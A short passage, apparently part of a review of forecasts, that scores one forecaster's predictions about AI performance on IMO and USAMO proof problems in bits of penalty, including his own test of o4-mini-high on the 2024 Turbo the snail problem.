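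Burnham's forecast of three problems was correct if it meant at least three, with a penalty of 0.7 bits, but wrong if it meant only enough for bronze or silver, with a penalty of 1.3 bits. Either way, he underestimated how quickly language models would learn to write proofs. His evidence was their USAMO results from that spring.

Burnham's worst score is on the third forecast, where an outcome he had put at 5% happened, for a penalty of 4.3 bits. He had used a problem's slot as a stand-in for its difficulty, which didn't work in 2025. By one reader's count, only 8% of the problems in that slot had been as easy as that year's Problem 3. Burnham found nothing in the AI solutions to change his mind about the part of the forecast that concerned creativity.

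Burnham was pessimistic about creative problems partly because of his own test with the 2024 problem about Turbo the snail. He gave it to OpenAI's o4-mini-high 100 times, and the model never solved it, so its success rate was probably below 4%. He wrote that AI systems might solve the harder IMO problems "next year", and they did in 2026.
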